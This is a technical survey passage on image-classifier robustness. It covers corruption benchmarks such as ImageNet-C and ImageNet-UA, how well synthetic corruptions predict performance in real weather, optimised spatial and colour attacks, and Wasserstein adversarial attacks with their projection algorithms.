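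Resetting every corruption's severity levels by eye would make them comparable for viewers, but probably not for models. Drenkow and Unberath (2025), in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness*, compared four automatic quality scores with the accuracy of three classifiers over the 75 conditions of ImageNet-C. The scores are calculated without the original image, and three of the four come from research on predicting human ratings. Rank correlations between quality and accuracy ranged from 0.007 to 0.429, where 1 would mean the same order. For single images, the scores predicted whether the classifier would be right little better than guessing.

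Drenkow and Unberath also give a theoretical argument. A quality score and a classifier both take the image as input, but they may not respond to the same features in it, in which case the score may not help predict the classifier's accuracy. They accept that a relationship can still exist, since heavy damage to an image could easily lower both. Their case therefore depends mainly on the measured correlations, which are imprecise, with margins of about 0.2 either way. A score that compares each image with its original might do better than the four they tried.

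### Limits set by human performance

Thick enough fog hides the object in an image, but the benchmark keeps the original label. If people can name only 60% of the objects at some severity level, a model that also names 60% does as well as they do but still gets a 40% error rate. Hendrycks and Dietterich noted that fog often obscures an object's class more than brightness does. Dividing a model's errors by AlexNet's adjusts for difficulty, but it doesn't separate images that are hard for a network from images that nobody could identify.

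Human performance could set the limit instead. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu et al., 2022) takes this principle as its title. The limit would differ between corruptions, since people may tolerate a lot of added brightness but less blur. Setting it would require experiments with viewers for each corruption and each task, which is more work than compiling a table of program settings.

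In *CrowdCC*, Hasan and Peng (2026) fitted their severity levels to one task, counting people in crowds. They set the length of motion blur relative to the typical distance between neighbouring heads, so the blur covers more pixels when heads are further apart. They kept the contrast and colour of rain, and the brightness and colour of snow, within the ranges they found in real weather photographs. They also inspected rendered images to check that labelled heads were still visible. For the seven of their 23 corruptions that crop, warp or cover the picture, they removed the labels of heads that had disappeared. They warn that different corruptions at the same level may still differ in how strong they look and how hard they make counting.

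### Tests against real weather

Calibration makes a corruption more plausible, but a more direct test is whether models that do well on synthetic fog also do well in real fog. Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, ran this test on segmentation models, which label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a set of pictures taken in ordinary weather in and around Germany. The researchers applied the 15 corruptions to Cityscapes images at level 3, then compared each model's score on those images with its score on ACDC, a set of real driving images taken in fog, rain, snow and at night.

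| Synthetic corruption | Real condition in ACDC | Correlation between model scores |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all 15 | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues concluded that synthetic corruptions are a reliable stand-in for real ones when comparing models overall. For individual conditions, the table supports this only for snow. Synthetic fog predicts performance in real fog less well than synthetic frost does, and a correlation of 0.349 accounts for only about 12% of the variation between models. An operator who used the synthetic fog images to choose a car's vision system could easily pick the wrong one.

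The snow result is surprising because the synthetic snow doesn't look much like real snow to a person. Whether a corruption looks natural is separate from whether it predicts performance in practice.

Agnihotri and colleagues correlated raw scores, and a better segmentation model tends to score higher on any test. These correlations, including the 0.759, may therefore partly reflect general quality rather than specific resistance to bad weather. The comparison also used only level 3, because earlier work had found level 1 too weak and level 5 too strong.

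### Corruptions that follow the scene's geometry

One likely weakness of ImageNet-C's fog is that it ignores distance. In real fog, a car across the street stays visible while a car at the next junction fades out. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, built 20 corruptions, most of which use the depth of the scene. Their fog follows a standard optical model:

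I = R · t + A · (1 − t), with t = exp(−β · d).

Here R is the clean pixel value, A the brightness of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the thickness of the fog. t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. If a dark car with pixel value 50 is 10 metres away in fog with brightness 200 and β = 0.05 per metre, t is about 0.61 and the car has a pixel value of 109 in the foggy image. At 40 metres, t is about 0.14 and the car's pixel value is 180, almost as bright as the fog.

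Other corruptions in the set also use depth. Motion blur smears nearby objects more than distant ones, and defocus keeps one part of the scene sharp. If a 3D model of the scene is available, the program can also cast shadows or move the camera so that one object partly hides another, such as a plant in front of a fridge.

Most photographs come without depth measurements, so Kar and colleagues used another network to estimate depth and applied some of the corruptions to ImageNet. On scenes with known depth, a model's errors under corruptions made from estimated depth correlated at 0.79 with its errors under those made from true depth. Using depth adds little computing time. Blurring 128 images with depth took 0.87 seconds on one graphics processor, compared with 0.54 seconds for ordinary defocus blur.

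The evidence that these images are closer to reality is indirect. Kar and colleagues compared their defocus with that of Adobe After Effects, a commercial visual effects program, on 200 images. A model's errors on the two versions correlated at 0.80, and ordinary defocus blur matched the After Effects version less well. But After Effects images are also synthetic, and the comparison did not cover fog. Agnihotri and colleagues left 3D corruptions for future work, so their study doesn't show whether adding depth would raise the weak fog correlation.

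Kar and colleagues set their severity levels by matching each corruption to its ImageNet-C counterpart on average structural similarity, so that both versions of motion blur, for example, have the same average at each level. This makes the two sets easier to compare, but it ties the new levels to a measure that Sen and colleagues found to be a poor match for what viewers notice.

### From corrupted copies to new photographs

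Every image in ImageNet-C is an altered copy of a photograph from the original test set. Deployed models also have to classify new photographs, with different objects, angles and backgrounds. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined whether robustness to corruptions carries over to such photographs. They tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, including 38 corruptions and several sets of unaltered photographs. One of these sets, ImageNetV2, was newly collected using the same procedure as the original test set.

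Taori and colleagues first separated robustness from general accuracy. A model that falls from 80% on the original test to 75% on new photographs loses 5 points, while one that falls from 90% to 76% loses 14 but still scores higher on the new photographs. They plotted the accuracy of ordinary models on both tests and fitted a curve β(x), which predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy x on the original test. A model's effective robustness is its actual accuracy on the new photographs minus this prediction. If ordinary models with 80% on the original test usually reach 70% on the new one, the first model has an effective robustness of 5 points.

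Effective robustness to corruptions was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24). Several models did far better than expected on corrupted images but no better than expected on new photographs. Training on much larger and more varied collections was the only approach that helped across several sets of new photographs, and the gains were small. In the best case, the loss of accuracy on ImageNetV2 fell from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

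This need not contradict the ACDC result, because the two studies measured different things. Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores on real bad weather, which several of the synthetic corruptions imitate. Taori and colleagues removed the effect of general accuracy and looked at new photographs that need not contain any fog, noise or blur. A model can handle snow well and still fail to recognise a chair from an unusual angle. Taori and colleagues warned against using their results to dismiss work on corruptions, which they considered worth studying in their own right.

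### Overfitting to a known list

Corruption scores can also mislead once developers know which corruptions are tested. Developers may avoid training on the 15 corruptions themselves but use random alterations that resemble them, which raises the score without making the model more robust to other corruptions. To test for this, Eric Mintun and his co-authors built ImageNet-C-bar in 2021, using corruptions chosen to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Recent training methods based on altered images did significantly worse on it.

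Results on different lists still largely agree. When Kar and colleagues compared published robust models on ImageNet-C and on their 3D version, the broad trends were similar, and they noted that earlier work had found the same even with corruptions designed to be dissimilar. Some comparisons between particular methods did change. A method that trains on learned noise had a better mCE on ImageNet-C than AugMix, which mixes several altered copies of an image, but the two performed about equally on the 3D corruptions. A high score on a fixed list is some evidence of wider robustness, but small differences between leading methods may just reflect which one suits the list.

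### Results for current models

Corruptions still greatly reduce the scores of recent models. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* covers 76 segmentation models and 61 object detectors. Over the years, scores on clean images have risen faster than the lowest score across corruptions. Transformer-based segmentation models were significantly more robust than convolutional ones. Even InternImage, one of the most robust segmentation models tested, lost a good deal of accuracy.

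Corruption caused by the camera particularly reduced the accuracy of the 26 crowd-counting models in Hasan and Peng's benchmark. Blurring the distant part of the scene raised the average counting error by 99%, and overexposed highlights raised it by 86%. Haze raised it by 84%, but cast shadows raised it by only 11.5%. A model's accuracy on clean images did not reliably predict its accuracy on corrupted ones.

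CLIP, an early and still common vision-language model, learns from images and text to match pictures with written descriptions. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that CLIP classified 25.7% of ImageNet-C images correctly on average. Its accuracy averaged 13.7% under noise, 22.9% under blur, 38.8% under weather and 24.4% under the digital corruptions. The paper's own method, which adjusts the model during use, raised the overall average only to 26.3%. A rival method left the average almost unchanged at 25.8% but cut accuracy under Gaussian noise from 13.0% to 9.6%.

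CLIP did best under brightness, at 55.0%. Brightness harmed it much less than Gaussian noise did, even though Becker and colleagues, using different photographs, measured a larger pixel error for brightness at all five severity levels.

Newer benchmarks for vision-language models mostly extend the list. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) tests 11 models from the Qwen, InternVL, Molmo and Gemma families under 133 settings, comprising 42 corruptions at three levels each and seven changes that are either on or off. Its questions range from those that depend mainly on the picture to those that need more reasoning. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark with 14 corruptions found only a weak correlation between vision-language models' accuracy and their robustness. It also cites a study of 84 CLIP models, which found that sensitivity to blur depended strongly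 on the design of the image encoder.

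## Corruptions whose settings an optimiser chooses

A program that blurs a photograph has settings, such as the strength of the blur at each point. ImageNet-C fixes these settings in advance, so an attacker can only choose from its list. If the image changes smoothly as the settings change, an attacker can instead use the gradient of the model's loss to adjust the settings step by step. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (2019), Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues built 19 attacks this way, 18 of them new.

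### Gradient steps on settings instead of pixels

Each attack is a function A that takes a photograph x and a list of settings δ and returns an altered photograph. With a budget ε, the perturbation set is

S(x) = {A(x, δ) : ‖δ‖p ≤ ε}.

The norm here measures the corruption's settings, δ, rather than the pixels. PGD runs as usual, except that it computes the gradient with respect to δ and projects δ back into its budget. Projection is easy because the allowed settings form an ordinary ℓ2 or ℓ∞ ball, whereas the snowy versions of a photograph form a set with no simple shape.

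The Blur attack shows how this works:

1. A Gaussian filter, which averages each pixel with its neighbours, produces a blurred copy of the photograph.
2. Each pixel gets a setting δ that mixes the two versions: new value = original + δ · (blurred − original). Suppose one pixel has the value 200 in the original and 120 in the blurred copy, and δ starts at zero.
3. The attack computes the gradient. If the loss rises by 0.02 for each level that this pixel darkens, and raising δ from 0 to 1 would darken it by 80 levels, the gradient for δ is 0.02 × 80 = 1.6. It is positive, so more blur at this point raises the loss.
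4. A step of 0.03 moves the pixel from 200 to 197.6.
5. The medium budget is 0.3 in ℓ∞. After ten steps in the same direction the pixel has reached 176, and projection cancels any further increase.

The attack in the example also smooths the grid of settings, so neighbouring pixels get similar amounts of blur. Most of the 19 attacks took only slightly longer to run than ordinary PGD.

### The ImageNet-UA benchmark

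Kaufmann and colleagues chose eight of the attacks for their variety and effectiveness, and made them the core of a benchmark called ImageNet-UA. Developers are not allowed to train on these eight, because the benchmark is meant to measure robustness to attacks that a developer did not foresee. Developers can use the other eleven, including Blur and Fog, to tune defences.

| Attack | What the optimiser sets | Medium budget | Accuracy, random settings (%) | Accuracy, optimised settings (%) |
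|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | Values in the compressed image | 3/255 (ℓ∞) | 74.3 | 0 |
| Snow | Brightness of each snowflake | 15 (ℓ2) | 74.8 | 3.1 |
| Pixel | Strength of pixelation in each block | 5 (ℓ2) | 74.1 | 4.8 |
| Elastic | Direction and distance each pixel moves | 0.25 (ℓ2) | 62.8 | 22.2 |
| Glitch | Shift of the colour channels in horizontal bars | 0.05 (ℓ∞) | 55.8 | 10 |
| Wood | Shape of overlaid rings | 0.05 (ℓ∞) | 55.7 | 30.8 |
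| Gabor | Points that generate striped noise | 0.04 (ℓ∞) | 47.7 | 30.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | Colours and edges of overlaid polygons | 0.1 (ℓ∞) | 6.3 | 4.3 |

*The accuracies are for an ordinary ResNet-50 on 1,000 images, of which it classified 75.2% correctly before any change. They come from a side experiment in which the optimised attacks were weaker than in the main benchmark.*

The researchers picked a low, a medium and a high budget separately for each attack, and they mostly report results for the medium budgets. The benchmark's score, UA2 (unforeseen adversarial accuracy), is the plain average of a model's accuracy under the eight attacks. The large version of DINOv2 has a UA2 of 27.7%.

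UA2 therefore takes the worst case within each attack and averages across attacks. An adversary who could also choose the attack would do more damage. DINOv2's lowest accuracy is 14.2%, under Snow, so its accuracy against such an adversary can't be higher than that.

To check that the medium budgets preserve labels, Kaufmann and colleagues had four people label each image and took the majority answer. The raters got 95.4% of unaltered images right, between 90.0% and 93.4% for seven of the attacks, and 80.2% for Glitch. They marked 16% of the Glitch images as corrupted or ambiguous. The task was multiple choice, and the instructions said one of the labels was correct, which probably helped with badly damaged images. Still, people did far better than any model in the benchmark.

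### Random and optimised settings rank models differently

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared six versions of ResNet-50 that differ only in their training. AugMix, DeepAugment and Mixup are forms of data augmentation.

| Training | ImageNet-C mCE (lower is better) | Accuracy, random settings (%) | UA2, optimised settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 55.2 | 1.6 |
| AugMix | 65.7 | 59.1 | 3.5 |
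| DeepAugment | 61.1 | 60.2 | 3.0 |
| Mixup | 69.2 | 59.9 | 4.8 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ of 8/255 | 85.1 | 40.6 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 of 5 | 89.0 | 43.2 | 13.9 |

The two adversarially trained models rank last when the corruption settings are random and first when an optimiser chooses them. They do poorly with random settings largely because they are less accurate on clean images, at about 55% compared with 76% for standard training. Scores with random settings roughly follow ImageNet-C scores, so a model's ImageNet-C score is a poor guide to how it will do once an attacker chooses the settings.

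Adversarial training with either pixel norm improved ResNet-50's accuracy under all eight core attacks, but by less than two points for Gabor and Kaleidoscope. Training with ℓ2 worked better than with ℓ∞, the norm used in most robustness research. On the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark, adding PixMix data augmentation to ℓ∞ training raised UA2 from 37.3% to 45.1%. A method that learns which noise to train on reached 51.1%, compared with 39.8% for the best pixel-norm training in the same comparison.

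Among the leading ImageNet models, DINOv2 scored 27.7%, an adversarially trained vision transformer 25.8%, and ConvNeXt-V2-large 19.2%. ConvNeXt-V2-large had no adversarial training, and ordinary PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 reduced its accuracy to zero. A model can therefore partly resist these corruptions without resisting adversarial pixel noise at all.

DINOv2's lead is doubtful, however. DINOv2 kept 15.3% accuracy under ordinary PGD with the same pixel budget, but 0.0% under the stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 fell only from 38.9% to 33.8%. UA2 also uses ordinary PGD, so it may overstate DINOv2's robustness.

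### Rotation and translation: three settings and a bad gradient

Rotating and shifting a photograph takes only three settings: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) allowed rotations of up to 30° either way and shifts of up to about 10% of the image size. They compared several ways of finding a harmful combination. One of these, a grid search, tried five values for each shift and 31 angles, or 5 × 5 × 31 = 775 versions of each image.

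| Accuracy of standard models (%) | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 99.31 | 92.62 | 75.96 |
| One random transformation | 94.23 | 60.93 | 63.39 |
| 200 gradient steps | 79.84 | 62.69 | 63.12 |
| Worst of 10 random transformations | 73.32 | 20.13 | 47.83 |
| Grid search | 26.02 | 2.80 | 31.42 |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, 200 gradient steps did about as well as a single random transformation. The gradient is correct at each point, but the loss rises and falls repeatedly as the image rotates, so the attack gets stuck on low peaks. On MNIST the loss has fewer peaks, but it has large flat regions where the attack has no slope to follow. Mądry and colleagues found that the many peaks in pixel attacks have similar heights, so getting stuck on one matters less.

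Grid search works here only because there are so few settings. A later study, *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019), used the same 775 transformations and confirmed that the grid finds most harmful rotations and shifts. But gradient search works better for the high-dimensional attacks in ImageNet-UA. In one comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues, 1,000 random tries per image left accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient search reduced it to 7.2%.

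Rotation also moves the corners of a photograph out of the frame, so part of the drop in accuracy might come from missing content. Engstrom and colleagues tested this by placing each image on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and training new models on the padded images. Grid search still reduced ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%.

Adversarial training with pixel noise made an MNIST model far more vulnerable to rotations and shifts, lowering its accuracy under grid search from 26.02% to 1.20%. OpenAI's *testing robustness*, a post about the 2019 version of Kaufmann and colleagues' work, also warns that robustness to one known distortion can reduce robustness to others.

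Random rotations during training barely helped on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues had more success when they tried ten random transformations of each training image and trained on the worst. This raised accuracy under grid search from 31.42% to 52.76%, but made training about six times as slow. Taking a majority vote over several random transformations at test time raised accuracy further, to 56%.

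### Smooth displacement of pixels

An attacker can bend a picture instead of moving all of it together. *Spatially Transformed Adversarial Examples* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) introduced StAdv, which gives every pixel its own horizontal and vertical displacement. Each pixel of the new image takes its value from a slightly displaced point in the original. That point usually falls between pixels, so the program takes a weighted average of the four nearest. If it lies a quarter of the way from a pixel of value 100 to one of value 200 in the same row, the result is 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 200 = 125. The value changes gradually as the point moves, so the optimiser can use gradients to choose the displacements.

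A CIFAR-10 image has 2 × 32 × 32 = 2,048 such settings, far too many for a grid. StAdv minimises

L_adv + τ · L_flow,

where L_adv falls as the classifier moves towards the attacker's chosen wrong label, L_flow adds up the differences in displacement between neighbouring pixels, and τ sets the balance. The search uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method that also estimates how the slope changes.

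StAdv made two undefended CIFAR-10 networks give the chosen wrong label about 99% of the time. It succeeded in 49.2% and 31.6% of attempts against versions of these networks trained on PGD noise, while the pixel attacks in the comparison succeeded in at most 22.8% and 14.9%.

The evidence on realism is better than for most attacks. Xiao and colleagues showed 93 people an original photograph and its altered version side by side for two seconds and asked which looked more realistic. They chose the altered version in 47.01% of 2,740 answers, compared with the 50% expected if the altered images looked as realistic as the originals. People might have noticed more of the changes with more time.

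However, StAdv has no fixed budget. L_flow is only a penalty, so the optimiser can accept more distortion when a model is harder to fool. L_flow also compares each displacement only with its neighbours, so moving the whole picture 20 pixels to the left adds no penalty. Without a perturbation set, researchers can report how often StAdv succeeds but not a robust accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues' Elastic attack fixes this by limiting the ℓ2 norm of the displacements and smoothing them with a Gaussian filter. Raters still labelled 92.0% of its images correctly.

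### Recolouring

The same approach works for colour. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples by Spatial Chroma-Shift* (2021) moves an image's colour information instead of whole pixels. ReColorAdv, which Cassidy Laidlaw and Soheil Feizi introduced in 2019, recolours the whole picture with a single rule. The rule's settings determine which new colour replaces each old one, and a budget limits how far any colour may change. All pixels of the same red become the same new red, so a red car may look slightly more orange but won't become speckled. The search for settings is easy because the new colours vary smoothly with them and the limit on each colour is simple to enforce.

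The HSV attack in Kaufmann and colleagues' collection gives the optimiser more freedom. It converts the image to hue, saturation and brightness and runs PGD on those values, with a medium ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 and a Gaussian filter to smooth the result.

Viewers often notice recolouring. In a study with 346 participants, Fazlija (2025) tested three colour-space attacks and three attacks based on diffusion models, a type of image generator. None of the six made imperceptible changes. GPT-4o, a vision-language model, consistently detected only four of the six, so it can't fully replace human viewers in such tests. The altered images may keep their labels, since an orange car is still a car.

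### Budgets without a common unit

A budget of 15 for snowflake brightness and one of 3/255 for JPEG values measure different things, so their sizes cannot be compared. The results with random settings suggest that the budgets in ImageNet-UA differ greatly in effect. Random snow lowers ResNet-50's accuracy by less than half a point. Kaleidoscope's random polygons lower it by almost 69 points, so the Kaleidoscope score has little to do with optimisation.

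UA2 gives all eight attacks equal weight, so these choices affect the ranking. DINOv2 scores 46.2% under Kaleidoscope, and the adversarially trained vision transformer scores 8.1%. Without Kaleidoscope, the transformer would lead DINOv2 by 28.3% to 25.1%.

Each attack also covers only one kind of change. Neither a rotation attack nor a snow attack covers a tilted photograph taken in snow. Engstrom and colleagues combined rotations and shifts with pixel noise and found that the accuracy losses roughly added up, so testing each kind separately can miss much of the damage.

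Even within one family of corruptions, the settings that an attack finds may never occur naturally. ResNet-50 classified 74.8% of snowy images correctly when the brightness of the flakes was random, but only 3.1% when an attack optimised it. Almost all the damage came from coordinating the brightness of different flakes, which weather doesn't do. The 3.1% is therefore of little use for judging safety in winter driving, though it matters if an attacker can edit the image. Kaufmann and colleagues had such attackers in mind, and mention advertisers who alter the pixels of their adverts to get past ad blockers. Some of their attacks, such as Wood and Kaleidoscope, don't imitate any common corruption.

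### Between the average and the worst case

A test could give harmful settings extra weight without letting a single freak setting decide the result. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, proposed a score that does this. They draw changes δ at random from a chosen distribution and combine the losses L(δ) as

(average of L(δ)^q)^(1/q).

With q = 1 this is the average loss, and as q approaches infinity it becomes the largest loss. Suppose four random fog settings give losses of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 4:

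| q | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 10 | 3.48 |
| 100 | 3.94 |
| ∞ | 4 |

The score also depends on how common the bad settings are. If one setting in a million gives a loss of 4 and all the others give zero, the worst case is 4, but the score is about 1.0 for q = 10 and 3.48 for q = 100. An operator who knew how often each thickness of fog occurs could build those frequencies into the distribution. Rice and colleagues drew pixel noise uniformly from an ℓ∞ ball, which doesn't reflect how often different kinds of noise occur in practice.

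The choice of q can change which model looks better. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value, a standard network had an average loss of 0.453 and an adversarially trained one had 0.733. At q = 10 the order had already reversed, with 0.841 for the standard network and 0.734 for the adversarially trained one.

The score takes a lot of computation to estimate at high values of q, because a few rare, high losses dominate it and random draws usually miss them. Rice and colleagues instead drew a chain of samples, starting from the plain distribution and using gradients to move gradually towards changes with a higher loss. They estimated the score as the geometric mean of the losses along the chain. They used 500 gradient steps per image on CIFAR-10 (50 samples with 10 steps each) and 2,000 on MNIST.

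For the standard CIFAR-10 network at q = 100, this method's estimate was 2.718, while 500 random draws gave 1.153. Even at q = 1,000, its estimate was 4.991, far below the loss of 18.142 that PGD found. The worst pixel noise makes up so little of the perturbation set that it hardly affects the score. For rotations, flips, crops and changes of scale, which have only a few settings, the estimate at q = 1,000 was 4.889, and the largest loss found was 5.625.

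Training on this score takes even more computation, because the developer has to repeat the sampling for every batch. On MNIST, models trained with the chain of samples mostly did better at high q than those trained with random draws. On CIFAR-10, Rice and colleagues found that the number of samples needed made training difficult, and they left open how best to estimate the score during training.

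## Wasserstein distance: the cost of moving pixel intensity

Each attack in ImageNet-UA needs its own budget, because snowflake brightness and pixel displacement have no common unit. *Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) proposed a single measure for small shifts, rotations and distortions. If an image is thought of as a layer of sand that is deeper where the image is brighter, the Wasserstein distance, or earth mover's distance, is the least work needed to turn one layer into another, where work is the amount of sand times the distance it travels.

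### The transport problem

Take an image with n pixels and divide every value by the total, so that the values add up to 1. A transport plan Π is an n × n table in which Πᵢⱼ is the amount of intensity that goes from pixel i to pixel j. A cost matrix C lists the distance between every two pixels. The Wasserstein distance between images x and z is

W(x, z) = the minimum, over all plans Π ≥ 0, of Σ Πᵢⱼ · Cᵢⱼ.

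The plan's marginal constraints require row i to add up to xᵢ, the intensity that pixel i starts with, and column j to add up to zⱼ, the intensity that pixel j ends with. In colour images, Wong and colleagues let intensity move only within its own colour channel. A budget of 0.1 allows 10% of the intensity to move by one pixel, or 5% by two.

Suppose an image is a single row of six pixels with the values (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0, 0).

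| Change | New row | Wasserstein distance | ℓ∞ change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift right by one pixel | (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0, 0) | 1 | 1/3 |
| Spread evenly | (1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/6) | 1.5 | 1/6 |

The shift moves all the intensity by one pixel, giving a Wasserstein distance of 1. Spreading the intensity evenly moves half the value of each of the three bright pixels three places to the right, giving a distance of 3 × 1/6 × 3 = 1.5. The shifted row is therefore closer to the original under Wasserstein distance, although the grey row is closer under ℓ∞.

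For a single row, a quicker way to compute the distance is to add up the gaps between the two rows' running totals. These totals are 1/3, 2/3, 1, 1, 1, 1 for the original and 1/6, 2/6, 3/6, 4/6, 5/6, 1 for the grey row, and the gaps add up to 1.5 again. Two-dimensional images have no such formula.

### Projection with a table of n² entries

The images within a given Wasserstein distance of the original form a convex set, unlike the shifted copies of a photograph, so PGD has exactly one nearest point to project onto at each step.

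That point is hard to find. The attack must find the image z closest to the current one, and a plan that turns the original into z with a transport cost within the budget. A 28 × 28 digit has 784 pixels, so its plan has 614,656 entries. The plan for one colour channel of a 224 × 224 photograph has about 2.5 billion. Solving this problem exactly with a general-purpose program at every step of PGD would take far too long.

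Wong and colleagues made the problem smaller by adding an entropy term, (1/λ) · Σ Πᵢⱼ log Πᵢⱼ, to the quantity that the projection minimises. This term favours plans that spread intensity over many routes, and it forces the best plan into the form

Πᵢⱼ = exp(αᵢ) · exp(−ψ · Cᵢⱼ − 1) · exp(βⱼ).

The program now needs only one number αᵢ for each pixel that sends intensity, one βⱼ for each pixel that receives it, and a single ψ that acts as a price on distance. For the digit, that is 1,569 numbers instead of 614,656. These are the dual variables of the problem. The algorithm, projected Sinkhorn iteration, adapts a standard method that alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table:

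1. Set α so that each row of the plan adds up to that pixel's original intensity.
2. Set β so that each column adds up to the value of that pixel in the projected image.
3. Raise the price ψ if the plan exceeds the budget, or lower it if the plan is under budget.
4. Repeat until the numbers settle, then read off the projected image as wⱼ − βⱼ/λ, where w is the image before projection.

Each round still involves every pair of pixels, so Wong and colleagues let intensity move only within a 5 × 5 square around its starting pixel, which leaves 25 possible destinations per pixel. With this limit, projecting a batch of 100 CIFAR-10 images took 30 to 40 rounds of about 0.02 seconds each, or about 0.6 to 0.8 seconds in total, whereas ℓ∞ projection only clips each value.

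An ordinary ResNet-18 classified 94.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attacks with a budget of 0.01 fooled it on a quarter of the images, and a budget of 0.1 reduced its accuracy to 3%. Adversarial training with the same kind of attack produced a model with 80.7% accuracy on clean images and 76% at a budget of 0.1. The accuracy of a smaller network certified against ℓ∞ changes of up to 2/255 fell only from 66% to 61% under Wasserstein attacks, so some of its protection carried over.

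### Dimming at no cost

Dividing every pixel by the image's total intensity removes any difference in overall brightness. Hu, Salman and colleagues (2020) exploited this in *Improved Image Wasserstein Attacks and Defenses* with an attack that needs no optimisation. They divided the brightness of MNIST digits by 30, which leaves the Wasserstein distance at zero. Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained model misclassified 86% of the dimmed test images. Hu and colleagues corrected the definition by requiring the changed image to have the same total intensity as the original.

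Hu and colleagues also found an error in the projection. The projected image can contain values above the maximum brightness, which Wong and colleagues clipped, as in pixel-norm attacks. Clipping removes intensity, so it can push the image outside the Wasserstein budget. This rarely happened in the original attack, which often used less than half of its budget. With stronger attacks, clipped images exceeded the budget by 50% on average and sometimes by more than 200%. Hu and colleagues added the brightness limit to the projection itself, which made clipping unnecessary.

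Hu and colleagues then made the gradient step proportional to the gradient and allowed much larger steps. Wong and colleagues had used only the sign of each gradient value. The table shows the accuracy of Wong and colleagues' adversarially trained models under both attacks. Its budgets are multiplied by the number of pixels, so 100 for MNIST corresponds to about 0.13 before this scaling.

| Accuracy (%) at budget × pixels | 10 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
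|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, original attack | 100 | 100 | 94 | 91 |
| MNIST, Hu and colleagues' attack | 90 | 68 | 39 | 8 |
| CIFAR-10, original attack | 82 | 82 | 82 | 81 |
| CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues' attack | 68 | 35 | 20 | 9 |

On CIFAR-10 at a scaled budget of 100, larger steps alone lowered accuracy from 82% to 55%, and adding the new step direction lowered it to 20%. The improved attack took 38 minutes to run against an ordinary model on the whole MNIST test set, compared with 34 for the original attack, and it reduced the average budget needed to fool the model from 0.443 to 0.135.

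### Exact projection and faster attacks

*Stronger and Faster Wasserstein Adversarial Attacks* (Wu, Wang and Yu, 2020) traced much of the original attack's weakness to the entropy term. The paper's test took two random lists of 400 numbers at a Wasserstein distance of 0.797 and projected one onto a ball of radius 0.5 around the other. A correct projection ends at a distance of exactly 0.5, but Projected Sinkhorn ended between 0.267 and 0.437, depending on the strength of the entropy term. With a radius of 1, the list was already inside the ball and should not have moved, but the algorithm moved it to a distance between 0.356 and 0.555.

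In an attack, this error recurs at every step. Each projection pulls the image back towards the original, and if the gradient steps are small, the attack makes almost no progress. Weakening the entropy term reduces the error, but the algorithm then needs more rounds, and if the term is too weak, the algorithm fails numerically.

Wu and colleagues' first replacement computes the projection to high precision. It takes gradient steps on the transport plan instead of the image. For a fixed penalty per unit of distance, the program can solve each row of the plan separately by a quick sorting method. It finds the right penalty by repeatedly halving the range of possible values, and 15 halvings were usually enough. At each step, it searches higher if the resulting plan is over budget and lower if it is under.

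The other attack avoids projection by using the Frank–Wolfe method. At each step, it looks for the plan within the budget that would raise the loss most if the loss were linear with the current gradient. It then moves the current plan part of the way towards that one. Because the set of allowed plans is convex, the result stays within the budget. The method also uses a small entropy term, which doesn't slow it down.

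| Attack | CIFAR-10, budget 0.001 | CIFAR-10, budget 0.005 | ImageNet, budget 0.001 | ImageNet, budget 0.005 | Rounds per step, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Sinkhorn, strongest working setting | 89.9 | 65.6 | 61.2 | 38.1 | 79 |
| PGD with exact projection | 30.3 | 3.4 | 9.0 | 7.0 | 15 |
| Frank–Wolfe | 33.5 | 3.7 | 10.0 | 7.0 | 15 |

*Accuracy (%) of ordinary networks under attack, from Wu and colleagues.*

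The exact attack lowers CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 3% with one-twentieth of the budget that Wong and colleagues needed. Wu and colleagues describe their ImageNet results as the first for a Wasserstein attack, but they tested only 100 photographs.

The exact projection was also faster than projected Sinkhorn. On CIFAR-10, each round ran five to seven times faster and it needed about a fifth as many rounds, so a whole projection was roughly 30 times faster. On ImageNet, each round was only about twice as fast. Frank–Wolfe rounds were two to three times faster than those of the exact projection.

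The table understates the difference in strength. Wu and colleagues' results for their own attacks include a final correction that keeps all pixels within the valid brightness range, which weakens the attacks. They had no efficient way to do this for projected Sinkhorn, so they let that attack exceed the range.
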